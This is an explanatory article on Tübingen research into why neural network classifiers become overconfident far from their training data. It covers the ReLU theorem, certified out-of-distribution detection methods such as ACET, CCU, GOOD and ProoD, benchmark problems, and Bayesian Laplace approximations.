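# Uncertainty and overconfidence research by Philipp Hennig and Matthias Hein in Tübingen

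## Why standard networks become overconfident far from their data

A machine learning model is overconfident when the probabilities it attaches to its answers are higher than the share of those answers that are right. For example, a model that puts 99% on every answer and gets one in ten wrong is overconfident. Neural networks, the layered functions with adjustable weights behind most current machine learning, can give an answer a probability close to one even when the input resembles nothing in the training data. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that for a large family of networks this is bound to happen once the input is far enough from the training data. Their paper appeared at the computer-vision conference CVPR in 2019, and researchers at the University of Tübingen have since done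 much work to fix the problem.

### The Tübingen groups

Matthias Hein is Bosch endowed Professor of Machine Learning at the University of Tübingen. His university profile, *Matthias Hein*, lists his main interests as robust, safe and explainable learning systems and the theory of deep learning. He also has a newer project with Jonas Geiping on why AI systems become less safe when they run for long periods, according to Schmidt Sciences' *Matthias Hein* page.

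Philipp Hennig has held the Chair for the Methods of Machine Learning since 2018. According to the University of Tübingen's *Prof. Dr. Philipp Hennig*, he helped establish probabilistic numerics, a field that assigns uncertainty to the results of computations. In July 2026, the Tübingen AI Center (2026) announced his appointment as a director.

Hennig and Hein both belong to the Cluster of Excellence "Machine Learning: New Perspectives for Science", which the German Research Foundation (DFG) has funded since 2019. The DFG's project record, *EXC 2064*, lists four research areas. One of them, "Managing uncertainty", is meant to produce tools for estimating the uncertainty in data-driven scientific models and for using it to choose experiments. Hennig and the neuroscientist Philipp Berens coordinate this area (University of Tübingen, *Managing Uncertainty*). The four areas date from the first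 funding period, which ended in December 2025. A second, seven-year period began in January 2026. The University of Tübingen conceded in its announcement, *We Made It* (2025), that machine-learning methods still have weaknesses in reliability, robustness and interpretability, and said that the cluster would develop these methods further.

The cluster is one of several sources of support for this research. Hein and colleagues also thank the federal research ministry and a separate DFG programme. Hennig's chair receives funding from the state of Baden-Württemberg, European Research Council grants and other sources listed on the University of Tübingen's *Methods of Machine Learning* page.

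### Confidence, calibration and the distribution over weights

A classifier takes an input x, such as an image, and returns a probability for each of K classes. A neural network first computes one real number per class, the logits f₁(x), …, f_K(x). The softmax function then turns these into probabilities that sum to one:

pₖ(x) = exp(fₖ(x)) / (exp(f₁(x)) + … + exp(f_K(x)))

Adding the same number to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, so only the differences between logits matter. With two classes and a gap g between the logits, the larger probability is 1/(1 + exp(−g)).

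The classifier's confidence at x is the highest of the K probabilities. It can't fall below 1/K, its value when all classes are equally probable (uniform confidence). A classifier is calibrated if its stated probabilities match its results, so that about 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence are right. Calibration is an average over some distribution of inputs, normally the one that produced the training data. A calibrated classifier can therefore still go badly wrong on an out-of-distribution (OOD) input, one that comes from a different distribution.

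If a network were less confident on OOD inputs, a user could set a confidence threshold and send everything below it to a human. The usual measure of how well this separates the two kinds of input is the AUROC, the probability that a random in-distribution input receives a higher score than a random OOD input. Chance gives 0.5. Hein and colleagues trained one of their standard networks on small photographs of ten kinds of object. Its mean confidence was 0.949 on test photographs of those objects and 0.800 on pictures of house numbers, which show none of them. The AUROC was 0.850, so the network ranked the inputs fairly well, but its confidence on the house numbers was far above the appropriate 0.1, an even split across the ten classes.

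Before training, one can put a probability distribution, called the prior, over a network's weights. The prior typically favours small values, and updating it with the data gives the posterior. Training with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, finds the most probable weights under the posterior, called the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate. *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020) starts from the observation that standard training keeps only this estimate and discards the remaining uncertainty about the weights.

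A Gaussian process applies the same idea directly to functions, as a probability distribution under which their values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. Conditioned on data, it gives a mean and a variance at every input. With many common correlation functions, the variance far from the data returns to the level it had before conditioning. Ordinary networks have no comparable built-in mechanism for raising their uncertainty far from the data.

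### The theorem and its proof

The 2019 theorem covers ReLU networks, in which each hidden unit computes a weighted sum z of its inputs and outputs max(0, z). It also covers convolutional and residual layers, average and max pooling, and leaky ReLU, which outputs a small multiple of z when z is negative. Batch normalisation is included because at test time it only multiplies and shifts by fixed numbers.

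Each of a network's N hidden units is either on (z > 0) or off. For a fixed on-off pattern, every layer is an affine function (a linear map plus a constant), and so is their composition, f(x) = Vx + b, where V is a matrix with one row per class and b is a vector. The inputs that produce a given pattern are those that satisfy N linear inequalities. They form a polytope, a convex region with flat sides that may extend to infinity. There are at most 2^N patterns, so the input space divides into finitely many polytopes, and the network is affine on each.

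As a grows, the points ax trace a ray from the origin through the input x. Each region is convex, so if it contains two points on the ray, it also contains the segment between them. The ray therefore can't leave a region and later return to it. Since there are only finitely many regions, the ray must eventually enter one that it never leaves.

In that last region the logit of class k is a⟨vₖ, x⟩ + bₖ, where vₖ is the k-th row of V. Let m be the class for which ⟨vₖ, x⟩ is largest. Its lead over any other class j is

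a⟨vₘ − vⱼ, x⟩ + (bₘ − bⱼ)

The first term grows in proportion to a, while the second stays fixed. The confidence equals 1 / (1 + the sum of exp(−lead) over the other classes). As a grows, each exponential shrinks to zero, so the confidence approaches one.

The argument needs a unique winning class, which the two conditions provide. Hein and colleagues assume that V has no two identical rows in any region. If two classes shared the winning row, their gap would stay constant along the ray and the confidence would level off below one. The researchers regard the assumption as very weak, and it's hard to see how ordinary training would violate it in every outer region at once. Even with distinct rows, two classes tie when x is perpendicular to the difference of their rows. Such directions have measure zero, which is why the result holds "for almost any x". Nothing else, including the network's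 accuracy and the amount of training data, affects the limit. The same steps work for a ray from any starting point, not only the origin.

For example, suppose there are two classes and the gap between their logits along some ray is 0.5a. At a = 1 the confidence is 0.62, only a little above the 0.5 of a random guess. It rises to 0.993 at a = 10 and 0.99995 at a = 20.

Temperature scaling, which divides all logits by a constant T before the softmax, does not prevent overconfidence far from the data. Practitioners choose T on held-out data, where it often improves calibration. In the example, T = 4 lowers the confidence at a = 20 to 0.92. But the gap between the logits still grows with a, now as 0.125a, and at a = 80 the confidence is again 0.99995. Raising T to any fixed value only increases the distance at which the confidence gets this high. Rejecting inputs below some confidence threshold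 also fails, because the inputs farthest from the data have the highest confidence.

### How far is far enough

The proof shows that a suitable factor exists, but not how large it is. The result would matter little in practice if the factor had to be enormous, so Hein and colleagues measured it. In each of 10,000 trials, they multiplied an image of uniform random noise by a growing factor and recorded the smallest factor at which the network reached 99.9% confidence. They used networks with ordinary training, including weight decay, which by itself reduces overconfidence. They also clipped the scaled images back to the permitted range of pixel values and counted how many still received more than 95% confidence.

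| Training data | Median factor for 99.9% confidence | Above 95% confidence after clipping |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 1.5 | 98.7% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 28.1 | 99.9% |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs, 10 classes) | 8.1 | 99.9% |
| CIFAR-100 (photographs, 100 classes) | 9.9 | 99.8% |

For the digit network, noise 1.5 times as bright was typically enough. The other factors are larger but still modest, and a wrong unit or a badly set sensor could produce changes of that size.

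Pixel values lie between 0 and 1, so a valid image can't move off to infinity, and Hein and colleagues say the theorem doesn't directly apply to such images. The clipped images answer this objection, because they are valid inputs and nearly all of them kept their high confidence. But at a factor of 8.1 about seven pixels in eight are saturated, so this is evidence about bright speckle and not, for example, about a photograph of an unfamiliar animal. The theorem doesn't cover inputs like that photograph, which lie close to the training data, so their overconfidence has to be measured case by case. It applies most directly to data without a natural upper limit, such as many scientific measurements.

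### A classifier that does become uniform

One might suspect that any classifier with a softmax must behave this way. It need not. A radial-basis-function (RBF) network computes each logit as a weighted sum of bumps centred on the training points xᵢ:

fₖ(x) = Σᵢ αₖᵢ exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²)

Far from every training point all the bumps vanish. The logits go to zero together, their gaps close, and the softmax returns 1/K for each class. Hein and colleagues turned this into an explicit distance. Let r be the distance from x to the nearest training point, and let A be the largest value, over pairs of classes, of the summed absolute differences between their weights. If

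r² ≥ (1/γ) · log( A / log(1 + Kε) )

then every class probability lies within ε of 1/K. With γ = 1, A = 100, ten classes and ε = 0.01, the right-hand side is about 6.96, so beyond a distance of 2.64 every class receives between 9% and 11%. Because A sits inside a logarithm, even a hundredfold increase in the weights moves that distance only to about 3.4.

The difference comes from the functions that feed the softmax, not from the softmax itself. RBF functions fade to zero far from the data, while the linear pieces of a ReLU network continue forever. Hein and colleagues called finding an RBF-style guarantee for neural networks a very important open problem. They concluded that training networks to be less confident on noise could reduce the far-away overconfidence on images, but only a change of architecture could remove it. Two years later, Hein, Hennig and Kristiadi instead replaced the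 single estimate of the weights with a distribution.

### Smooth activations and normalisation

Many current networks no longer use ReLU. A common replacement is the GELU, which multiplies its input z by the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below z. The GELU is smooth, so the network has no polytopes and the 2019 proof doesn't apply. But the reason for the overconfidence largely still holds, because GELU and ReLU are asymptotically equal, as Hendrycks and Gimpel point out in *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)* (2016). For large positive z both return nearly z, and for large negative z both return nearly zero.

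*Exactness at Inference* (2026) warns against inferring a network's behavior from that of a single unit. A GELU grows on one side and flattens on the other, but the GELU network measured in the paper diverged on both sides. This is plausibly because a trained layer contains units with positive and negative input weights, so some are active whichever way the input goes. The paper also stresses that extending the ReLU theory to smooth activations "is not automatic", so the case for asymptotic overconfidence in GELU classifiers is strong but not fully proven.

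A layer norm takes the values of all units in a layer, subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation, separately for each input. If a larger input doubles all the values, the layer norm's output stays the same. Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, studied how this affects regression networks, which predict a number instead of a class. They used a known result that the output of an infinitely wide network after full training, averaged over random starting weights, equals the posterior mean of a certain Gaussian process. They proved that this average output grows without limit for some training sets if the network has no layer norm, but stays bounded for every training set if there is one layer norm anywhere in the network. A version of the result covers almost all popular activation functions, including GELU.

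Their experiments with ordinary finite networks agree with the theory. In one, Ziomek and colleagues trained networks on proteins with a small surface area and tested them on larger ones. The share of variance explained (R²) on the large proteins was 0.31 without a layer norm and 0.50 with one, while on small proteins the networks scored almost the same, 0.58 against 0.59 or 0.60. However, some of the weight settings that fit the training data equally well produce arbitrarily large outputs even with a layer norm, so the theoretical guarantee depends on which of these settings gradient descent reaches.

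The more important problem for classifiers is that a bounded logit gap can still be large. Suppose a layer norm with 512 units stands directly before the last layer. It rescales their values to a vector of length √512, about 22.6. If the weight vectors of two classes differ by a vector of length one, the gap between their logits can reach 22.6, which with two classes allows a confidence within two ten-billionths of one. Along a ray, the normalised values approach a limit that depends on the direction, and so does the confidence. The confidence need not approach one, but nothing draws it towards 1/K. The Danish doctoral thesis *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026) still describes miscalibration more broadly as a structural deficiency that larger models and datasets mitigate but do not resolve. Low confidence far from the data has to come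 from either what the network is trained on or how its weights are treated afterwards.

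## Training and certifying networks to be unsure

Hein's group began with the most direct way to lower a network's confidence on unfamiliar inputs, which is to include such inputs in its training. But a network can have low confidence on random noise and still become almost certain once someone alters the noise slightly, so the group then looked for methods that come with a proof of low confidence. All of these methods use a single setting of the weights, unlike the Bayesian networks that Hein and Hennig studied together.

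### Training on noise

Classifiers usually learn by minimising the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. In the paper that contains the 2019 theorem, Hein and colleagues added a penalty for confidence on noise images Z:

mean of −log p_y(x) over the training data + λ · mean of log maxₖ pₖ(Z) over noise images

The penalty is smallest when every class has probability 1/K. The researchers made the noise by shuffling the pixels of training images or drawing pixel values at random, then blurring the result and restoring its contrast. With λ = 1, half of each training batch was noise. They called the method confidence enhancing data augmentation (CEDA).

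CEDA controls the network's confidence only at the noise images it samples. On new noise images, a CEDA network trained on CIFAR-10 had a mean confidence of 0.100, the lowest possible value with ten classes. The researchers then ran an adversarial attack, a search that follows the gradient of the confidence with respect to the pixels. The attack found images close to these noise images on which the network's mean confidence was 0.985.

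Adversarial confidence enhancing training (ACET) runs this search during training and penalises the worst point it finds:

mean of −log p_y(x) + λ · mean over Z of [ max of log maxₖ pₖ(u) over all u with ‖u − Z‖∞ ≤ ε ]

The condition on u means that no pixel may change by more than ε, here 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. Training approximated the inner maximum with 40 gradient steps, and the test used a stronger attack with 200 steps.

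| Network trained on CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | CEDA | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test error | 8.87% | 8.87% | 8.44% |
| Mean confidence on noise | 0.825 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Mean confidence on adversarial noise | 1.000 | 0.985 | 0.112 |
| AUROC against house numbers (SVHN) | 0.850 | 0.978 | 0.981 |
| AUROC against other photographs (CIFAR-100) | 0.856 | 0.850 | 0.852 |

ACET removed almost all the overconfidence on adversarial noise without reducing accuracy. It also reduced overconfidence on images of house numbers, which were not in its training data. It made no difference on CIFAR-100, whose photographs look much like those in CIFAR-10 but show other objects.

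It also did not remove the overconfidence far from the data. The median factor by which an input had to be scaled to reach 99.9% confidence rose to 3 × 10¹⁵ for digits, 49.8 for house numbers and 45.3 for CIFAR-10, but stayed at 9.9 for CIFAR-100. All four factors are finite, as the theorem requires.

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich proposed a similar scheme, outlier exposure, at about the same time. It trains the network towards equal class probabilities on a large collection of real photographs instead of noise. This works much better on natural images. In a later comparison by Hein's group, outlier exposure raised the AUROC of a CIFAR-10 network against CIFAR-100 from 0.873 to 0.953. But it has no inner maximisation and no proof.

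### A density model inside the classifier

In *Towards Neural Networks That Provably Know When They Don't Know*, Meinke and Hein (2019) changed the classifier itself. They assumed that every input x comes from either the in-distribution i or an out-distribution o. The probability of class y is then the average of two predictions, p(y|x, i) and p(y|x, o), weighted by p(i|x) and p(o|x), the probabilities that x came from each distribution.

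The term p(y|x, i) is the output of an ordinary network. An input that has nothing to do with the task carries no information about the class, so Meinke and Hein set p(y|x, o) = 1/K. Bayes' rule turns p(i|x) and p(o|x) into densities, which gives

p(y|x) = [ p(y|x, i) · p(x|i) + (λ/K) · p(x|o) ] / [ p(x|i) + λ · p(x|o) ]

Here λ is the prior odds that an input is OOD, which they set to 1. The formula changes how confident the classifier is, but never which class ranks first. They named the method Certified Certain Uncertainty (CCU).

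Let r = p(x|i) / (λ · p(x|o)). Since p(y|x, i) is at most one,

p(y|x) ≤ (1/K) · (1 + Kr) / (1 + r)

If r goes to zero, this bound goes to 1/K, however confident the network inside is. It remains to show that r does go to zero far from the data. Meinke and Hein modelled each density as a mixture of 100 Gaussians and kept every out-distribution Gaussian wider than every in-distribution one. For a pair with widths σ < θ and the same centre, r at distance d is proportional to

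exp( −(d²/2) · (1/σ² − 1/θ²) )

which vanishes as d grows. Different centres add only terms linear in d, which the square eventually outweighs. For example, take one dimension, ten classes, σ = 1 and θ = 2. The bound on the confidence is 38% at d = 2 and 10.4% at d = 4.

The same formula gives a certificate for a whole ball of inputs. If each in-distribution Gaussian is evaluated at the smallest distance between its centre and any point in the ball, and each out-distribution Gaussian at the largest, the result is an upper bound on r throughout the ball.

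Meinke and Hein took 200 images of uniform noise and, around each, found the largest ball in which CCU's confidence provably stays below 1.1 divided by the number of classes, or 11% with ten classes. They then attacked CCU and nine other methods inside these balls, with 500 steps from each of 50 random starts. An attack succeeded if it reached a higher confidence than the network's median on real test images. On all five training datasets, attacks succeeded in 100% of cases against outlier exposure, at most 3.5% against ACET, and 0% against CCU.

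The test favours CCU because it uses only regions that CCU can certify. But none of these regions contains a training or test image, so high confidence there is an error. CCU's test error on CIFAR-100 was 25.9%, compared with 23.3% for the base network and 24.7% for outlier exposure. On CIFAR-10, the difference from the base network was only 0.2 percentage points.

### Certificates close to real images

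Mixtures of Gaussians model photographs poorly, so CCU's guarantee is of little use near photographs. In *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020) let an attacker change each pixel of a CIFAR-100 photograph by at most 0.01, which is hardly visible. The AUROC fell from 0.930 to 0.233 for a CCU network trained on CIFAR-10, and from 0.924 to 0.110 for outlier exposure.

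Their own method, Guaranteed Out-Of-distribution Detection (GOOD), uses interval bound propagation, which starts with an interval for each pixel, from x − ε to x + ε, and computes an interval for every unit, layer by layer. A unit's upper bound uses the upper end of an input's interval if the weight is positive and the lower end if it is negative. If a unit has weights 2 and −1, and its inputs lie in [0.4, 0.6] and [0.1, 0.3], its value is at most 2 · 0.6 − 0.1 = 1.1 and at least 2 · 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.5. Intervals for the differences between logits then give an upper bound on the confidence.

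The bound holds for every image within ε, including those that no attack has found. It may be loose, because different units may reach their extreme values on different images. GOOD therefore minimises the bound during training, on a large set of OOD photographs.

Some of those photographs showed CIFAR-10 objects, so training for low confidence on all of them also lowered the confidence on CIFAR-10 images, and the AUROC against unaltered CIFAR-100 images dropped to 0.700. Bitterwolf and colleagues raised it to 0.856 by applying the worst-case penalty only to the 80% of OOD images with the lowest bounds. The guaranteed AUROC, which replaces the confidence on each OOD image with its upper bound, was then 0.423, below chance but well above the 0.110 of outlier exposure under attack. For a network trained on house numbers, the guaranteed AUROC against CIFAR-100 was 0.973.

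The intervals widen from layer to layer, so GOOD needs fairly shallow networks. On CIFAR-10, the same network reached 90.1% accuracy with either GOOD or ordinary training, so GOOD loses accuracy because it can't use deeper networks. In *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021) reported about 91% for GOOD and reached 95.0% with a standard ResNet-18. When they tried to train GOOD on CIFAR-100, its accuracy stayed below 25%.

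### Moving the certificate to a second network

Their alternative, ProoD, leaves the classifier alone and certifies a small separate network, the discriminator, which estimates only the probability p(i|x) that an input is in-distribution. The combined output is

p(y|x) = p(y|x, i) · p(i|x) + (1/K) · (1 − p(i|x))

The classifier's own probability can't exceed one, so the confidence anywhere within ε of x is at most 1/K + (1 − 1/K) · max p(i|x′). For example, if interval bounds show that p(i|x′) stays below 0.2, a ten-class model's confidence can't exceed 28%. This limit holds for any classifier output, so the classifier can be of any size.

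ProoD also prevents asymptotic overconfidence. The discriminator's last hidden layer uses ReLU, so its values are never negative. Along a ray, each value eventually becomes linear in the scaling factor, so it must then either grow or stay constant. The output weights are all negative by construction, so if at least one value grows, the discriminator's logit falls without limit, p(i|x) goes to zero and the confidence goes to 1/K. The researchers found that at least one value grew in every case they checked.

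| Training data / OOD images | Method | Accuracy | AUROC, unaltered | AUROC, attacked | AUROC, guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 / house numbers | Outlier exposure | 94.9% | 0.973 | 0.000 | 0 |
| | ProoD | 95.0% | 0.983 | 0.541 | 0.533 |
| CIFAR-100 / house numbers | Outlier exposure | 77.3% | 0.923 | 0.000 | 0 |
| | ProoD | 77.2% | 0.915 | 0.198 | 0.197 |
| Nine types of animal from ImageNet / flowers | Outlier exposure | 97.1% | 0.969 | 0.002 | 0 |
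| | ProoD | 97.3% | 0.969 | 0.580 | 0.575 |

ProoD has almost the same accuracy and ordinary detection performance as outlier exposure, and its guarantees are very close to the results under attack. Still, 0.533 is barely above chance and 0.197 is far below it. In practice a user needs a threshold, so the relevant measure is the false-positive rate, the share of OOD inputs accepted when the threshold is set to accept 95% of in-distribution inputs. Meinke and colleagues concede that no current method, including theirs, can certify a useful false-positive rate under attack.

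Their experiments also show why certificates matter, since testing a network with attacks measures its robustness only to the attacks tried. In 2020, ACET had an AUROC of 0.880 against attacked images of house numbers. With retrained networks and a broader set of attacks, its AUROC was 0.046.

*Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (Rashid, Hacker and colleagues, 2024) presents a simpler method that fixes only the overconfidence far from the training data. It adds an extra class for OOD inputs. The logit of this class is a positively weighted sum of the squares of the last hidden layer's values, while the ordinary logits are linear in those values. Far from the data, the extra class's logit therefore grows faster than the others and becomes the largest along almost every ray.

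With CIFAR-10 as the training data, the false-positive rate on noise scaled by a factor of 10,000 was 0% for this method and 100% for outlier exposure. Averaged over six more ordinary OOD test sets, the rates were 6.0% and 11.7%. The proof covers only the limit, so it guarantees nothing about small changes to a photograph.

### Testing detectors on natural images

For most users, the hard cases are ordinary photographs of unfamiliar things. Researchers often test detectors using ImageNet-1K, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, as the in-distribution data. In *In or Out?*, Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023) inspected 400 random images from each of the common out-of-distribution test sets and found that many showed objects from ImageNet classes. The share was 59.5% for Places, 57.0% for Species and 25.6% for Textures. Some test categories overlap with ImageNet classes, as "hayfield"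 does with "hay", while other images contain an ImageNet object by chance.

Such errors penalise better models. One image shows a flying fox, which isn't an ImageNet class, in front of oranges, which are. A strong vision transformer recognised the oranges with high confidence, which counted as a mistake, while a weaker network mistook the animal for a squirrel monkey with low confidence, which counted as a success. For one strong detector, more than 85% of the supposed false positives on Species contained ImageNet objects.

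The three researchers then built NINCO ("No ImageNet Class Objects"), with 5,879 images in 64 classes, and checked every image themselves. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes it as a reliable benchmark because of this manual check. Few of the eleven detection methods the three researchers tried on NINCO did consistently better than the classifier's plain confidence. Several that did well on photographs failed on synthetic images as simple as a black square.

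One of the strongest methods uses the Mahalanobis distance. It takes the values φ(x) of the last hidden layer, called features, and computes the mean μ_c for each class and one covariance matrix Σ for all classes. An input counts as OOD if its distance to the nearest class is large:

min over c of (φ(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ(x) − μ_c)

Results differed greatly between models of similar accuracy. The false-positive rate on NINCO was 31.3% for one vision transformer and 58.2% for another. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) traced the difference to the length of the feature vectors. If the features of each class were Gaussian with a shared covariance, their lengths would hardly vary in 1,024 dimensions. In the poorly performing model, they varied widely both within and between classes, and short vectors received low distances whether or not the input was OOD. A black image produces little activity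 in the network and therefore a short vector, which explains the failures on synthetic images.

To fix this, they divide every feature vector by its length before computing the means and the covariance. This consistently improved detection across 44 ImageNet models, and the best model reached a false-positive rate of 18.4% on NINCO, a record at the time. However, the method is not guaranteed to work far from the data. In a ReLU network the features usually grow as the input moves outward along a ray, and the original distance grows with them. After normalisation only the features' direction counts, so the distance levels off and may stay small.

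No single detector has proved best since. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, compared many detectors on four smaller image datasets. In convolutional networks, scores based on the margin between classes did best on OOD images close to the training data, while scores based on the geometry of the features became more competitive on images further away. Still other scores did best in fine-tuned vision transformers. The researchers could predict a shortlist of good detectors from the geometry of a network's features on its training data, without any OOD examples for that network. This suggests that the choice of detector should depend on the model.

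### Do detectors measure the right thing?

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues against the whole approach. Low confidence means that a model doesn't clearly favour one of its classes, and a large feature distance means that an input produces unusual features. Neither is the same as the input coming from a different distribution. For example, a classifier trained to tell cats from dogs doesn't need to learn what distinguishes an aeroplane from both.

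They trained a network on images of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, and it reached 95% accuracy. Its features for dogs almost entirely overlapped with those for cats, and the Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the training classes with an AUROC of only 0.537. They also trained a linear classifier on the features of ImageNet and OOD images, as a stand-in for the best possible detector. Even with a very large pretrained model, its AUROC on a hard test set was more than five percentage points below perfect.

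They report that confidence-based scores do no better than chance on the "striped" images in Textures. This is weaker evidence than their experiment with dogs because, as Bitterwolf and colleagues had already pointed out, the striped images often show zebras, which are an ImageNet class.

The certificates remain mathematically valid despite this objection, because they concern a model's confidence rather than where an input came from. CCU and ProoD also come closer than most methods to what Li and colleagues ask for. CCU compares an in-distribution density with an out-distribution density, and ProoD's discriminator directly estimates the probability that an input is in-distribution.

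Both learn this from a particular collection of OOD images, so it may not carry over to other kinds. Li and colleagues found that an extra OOD class trained on cups and skyscrapers worked for bottles and cans but not for hamsters and mice. When Meinke and colleagues used a different photo collection for outlier exposure, the exposure no longer helped a CIFAR-100 network reject CIFAR-10 images (an AUROC of 0.774, against 0.777 without it). ProoD's discriminator alone scored just 0.561 on that task. Only the guarantee of uniform confidence far from the data doesn't depend on the choice of images, because it follows from the widths of the Gaussians or the signs of the weights.

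The objection applies more strongly to feature-based scores. Normalising the features can correct a badly fitted distance, but it can't separate a dog from a cat if the network gives both the same features. How much this matters depends on what the network has learned. Li and colleagues themselves find that pretraining on many classes generally helps. The best model had a false-positive rate of 18.4% on NINCO, so it rejected about four in five images of objects outside its classes.

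## A Gaussian distribution over the weights

Many settings of a network's weights fit the training data about equally well, but ordinary training keeps only one of them. Far from the data, these settings can predict different classes, each with near certainty. Where they disagree, averaging their predictions lowers the confidence. In *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig analysed what happens when a Gaussian describes the plausible weights. Their method can be applied to a trained network without retraining it.

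### The Laplace approximation

Training with weight decay minimises a loss L(θ) that equals, up to a constant, minus the logarithm of the posterior probability of the weights θ. At the minimum θ*, the MAP estimate, the gradient is zero. A second-order Taylor expansion around it therefore has no linear term:

L(θ) ≈ L(θ*) + ½ (θ − θ*)ᵀ H (θ − θ*)

Here H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives at θ*. Changing the sign and exponentiating gives a Gaussian with mean θ* and covariance Σ = H⁻¹, which is the Laplace approximation. In directions where the loss rises steeply, the data determine the weights well and the variance is small. In flat directions it is large. If the prior gives every weight the variance σ₀², then

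Σ = (H_data + I/σ₀²)⁻¹

where H_data is the curvature that comes from the data and I is the identity matrix. A larger σ₀² makes the Gaussian wider.

A ResNet-18 has about 11.7 million weights, so its full Hessian would have more than 10¹⁴ entries. Practical variants simplify it:

- The diagonal version keeps one variance per weight and ignores all correlations.
- The Kronecker-factored version treats each layer separately and builds its curvature from two small matrices. For a layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs, these hold about half a million numbers instead of 69 billion.
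- The last-layer version treats only the final layer's weights as uncertain. For a two-class ResNet-152, this requires inverting a single 2,048 × 2,048 matrix.

### From uncertain weights to a confidence

With two classes, a network needs only one logit f(x), and the probability of the first class is 1/(1 + exp(−f(x))). To find how the logit varies with the weights, the researchers replaced the network with its linear expansion around θ*:

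f_θ(x) ≈ f_θ*(x) + gᵀ(θ − θ*)

where g is the gradient of the logit with respect to the weights. A linear function of Gaussian weights is itself Gaussian, so the logit has mean m = f_θ*(x) and variance v = gᵀΣg. The last-layer version doesn't need this approximation, because the logit is already linear in the last layer's weights.

The prediction is the average of 1/(1 + exp(−f)) over this Gaussian. The integral has no closed form, but an approximation from around 1990 replaces the logistic function with a rescaled Gaussian distribution function, for which it does. The averaged probability is then about 1/(1 + exp(−z)), with

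z = m / √(1 + (π/8)v)

The denominator is at least one, so averaging moves the confidence towards one half, and moves it further when the variance is large. Since z has the same sign as m, the decision boundary does not move and a two-class network keeps the same accuracy.

### Why the confidence levels off

A ray eventually enters a region where the ReLU network is affine and never leaves it. The mean m and the gradient g then both grow in proportion to the distance. The standard deviation √v therefore does too, so the ratio of m to √v approaches a constant.

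For example, if a single feature has value d and its last-layer weight has the distribution N(2, 1), then m = 2d and v = d². At d = 10, the point estimate gives a logit of 20 and a confidence about two billionths below 1. The averaged prediction has z = 20/√40.3 = 3.15 and a confidence of 0.959. As d grows, z approaches 2/√(π/8) = 3.19 and the confidence approaches 0.961.

Very far out, the network is certain of the first class for any positive weight and of the second for any negative one. The distribution N(2, 1) puts 97.7% of its probability on positive weights, so the exact average approaches 0.977, slightly above the 0.961 from the approximation. The limit therefore depends on how much of the probability lies on weights of the same sign, and it can be high. With a mean weight of 4 instead of 2, the approximate formula gives 0.998.

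For a last layer with mean weights μ, the general bound is

limit of |z| ≤ ‖μ‖ / √((π/8) · λ_min(Σ))

where λ_min(Σ) is the smallest eigenvalue of the covariance, the variance in the Gaussian's narrowest direction. To prove it, let φ be the direction in which the feature vector grows along the ray. The mean is at most ‖μ‖ · ‖φ‖ and the variance is at least λ_min(Σ) · ‖φ‖², so the length of φ cancels. If all layers are uncertain, the bound is

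limit of |z| ≤ ‖u‖ / (s_min(J) · √((π/8) · λ_min(Σ)))

Here u is the network's slope in the last region, J is the derivative of that slope with respect to the weights, and s_min(J) is the smallest singular value of J. In networks without bias terms, the confidence also never exceeds its limit once the ray has entered its last region.

The bounds hold for any such Gaussian, whether or not it comes from Bayes' rule. The researchers also tried a Gaussian with the same variance in every direction. It also limited confidence far from the training data, but its predictions near the data lacked structure because it contained no information about the curvature.

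A bound below one can still be too weak to help. If ‖μ‖ is 2 and the smallest variance is 0.01, z may reach 31.9, which makes the confidence practically one. The theorems also apply only to two-class problems and rely on the approximate formula for z.

### What the experiments found

A larger prior variance σ₀² lowers the confidence everywhere, including on real data. The researchers chose σ₀² so that the model gave high probability to the right answers on held-out data and had low confidence on images of uniform noise. They then tested the model far from the training data, using uniform noise multiplied by 100 or 2,000. The similarity between the tuning and test images favours the method, although the researchers tuned only one number.

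For the two-class tests, they picked the two classes in each dataset that are hardest to tell apart and multiplied the noise by 100. The table gives the mean confidence.

| Two-class task from | Real data, ordinary | Real data, last-layer Laplace | Noise, ordinary | Noise, last-layer Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.9% | 79.4% | 100.0% | 67.5% |
| SVHN | 99.4% | 80.7% | 98.8% | 51.2% |
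| CIFAR-10 | 96.3% | 76.4% | 98.9% | 50.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 94.5% | 66.7% | 100.0% | 53.5% |

On CIFAR-10, confidence on noise fell almost to one half, and the AUROC rose from 0.113 to 0.995. But confidence on real images also fell, by about 20 percentage points. The predicted classes did not change, so a network that classifies nearly all its digits correctly became underconfident about them.

The results varied much more with all the classes and with noise multiplied by 2,000. Each cell gives the mean confidence on noise, with the AUROC in brackets.

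| Training data | Ordinary | Last-layer | Diagonal | Kronecker-factored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100.0% (0.001) | 99.9% (0.096) | 84.9% (0.537) | 55.6% (0.973) |
| SVHN | 98.7% (0.119) | 27.5% (0.996) | 60.8% (0.928) | 62.4% (0.940) |
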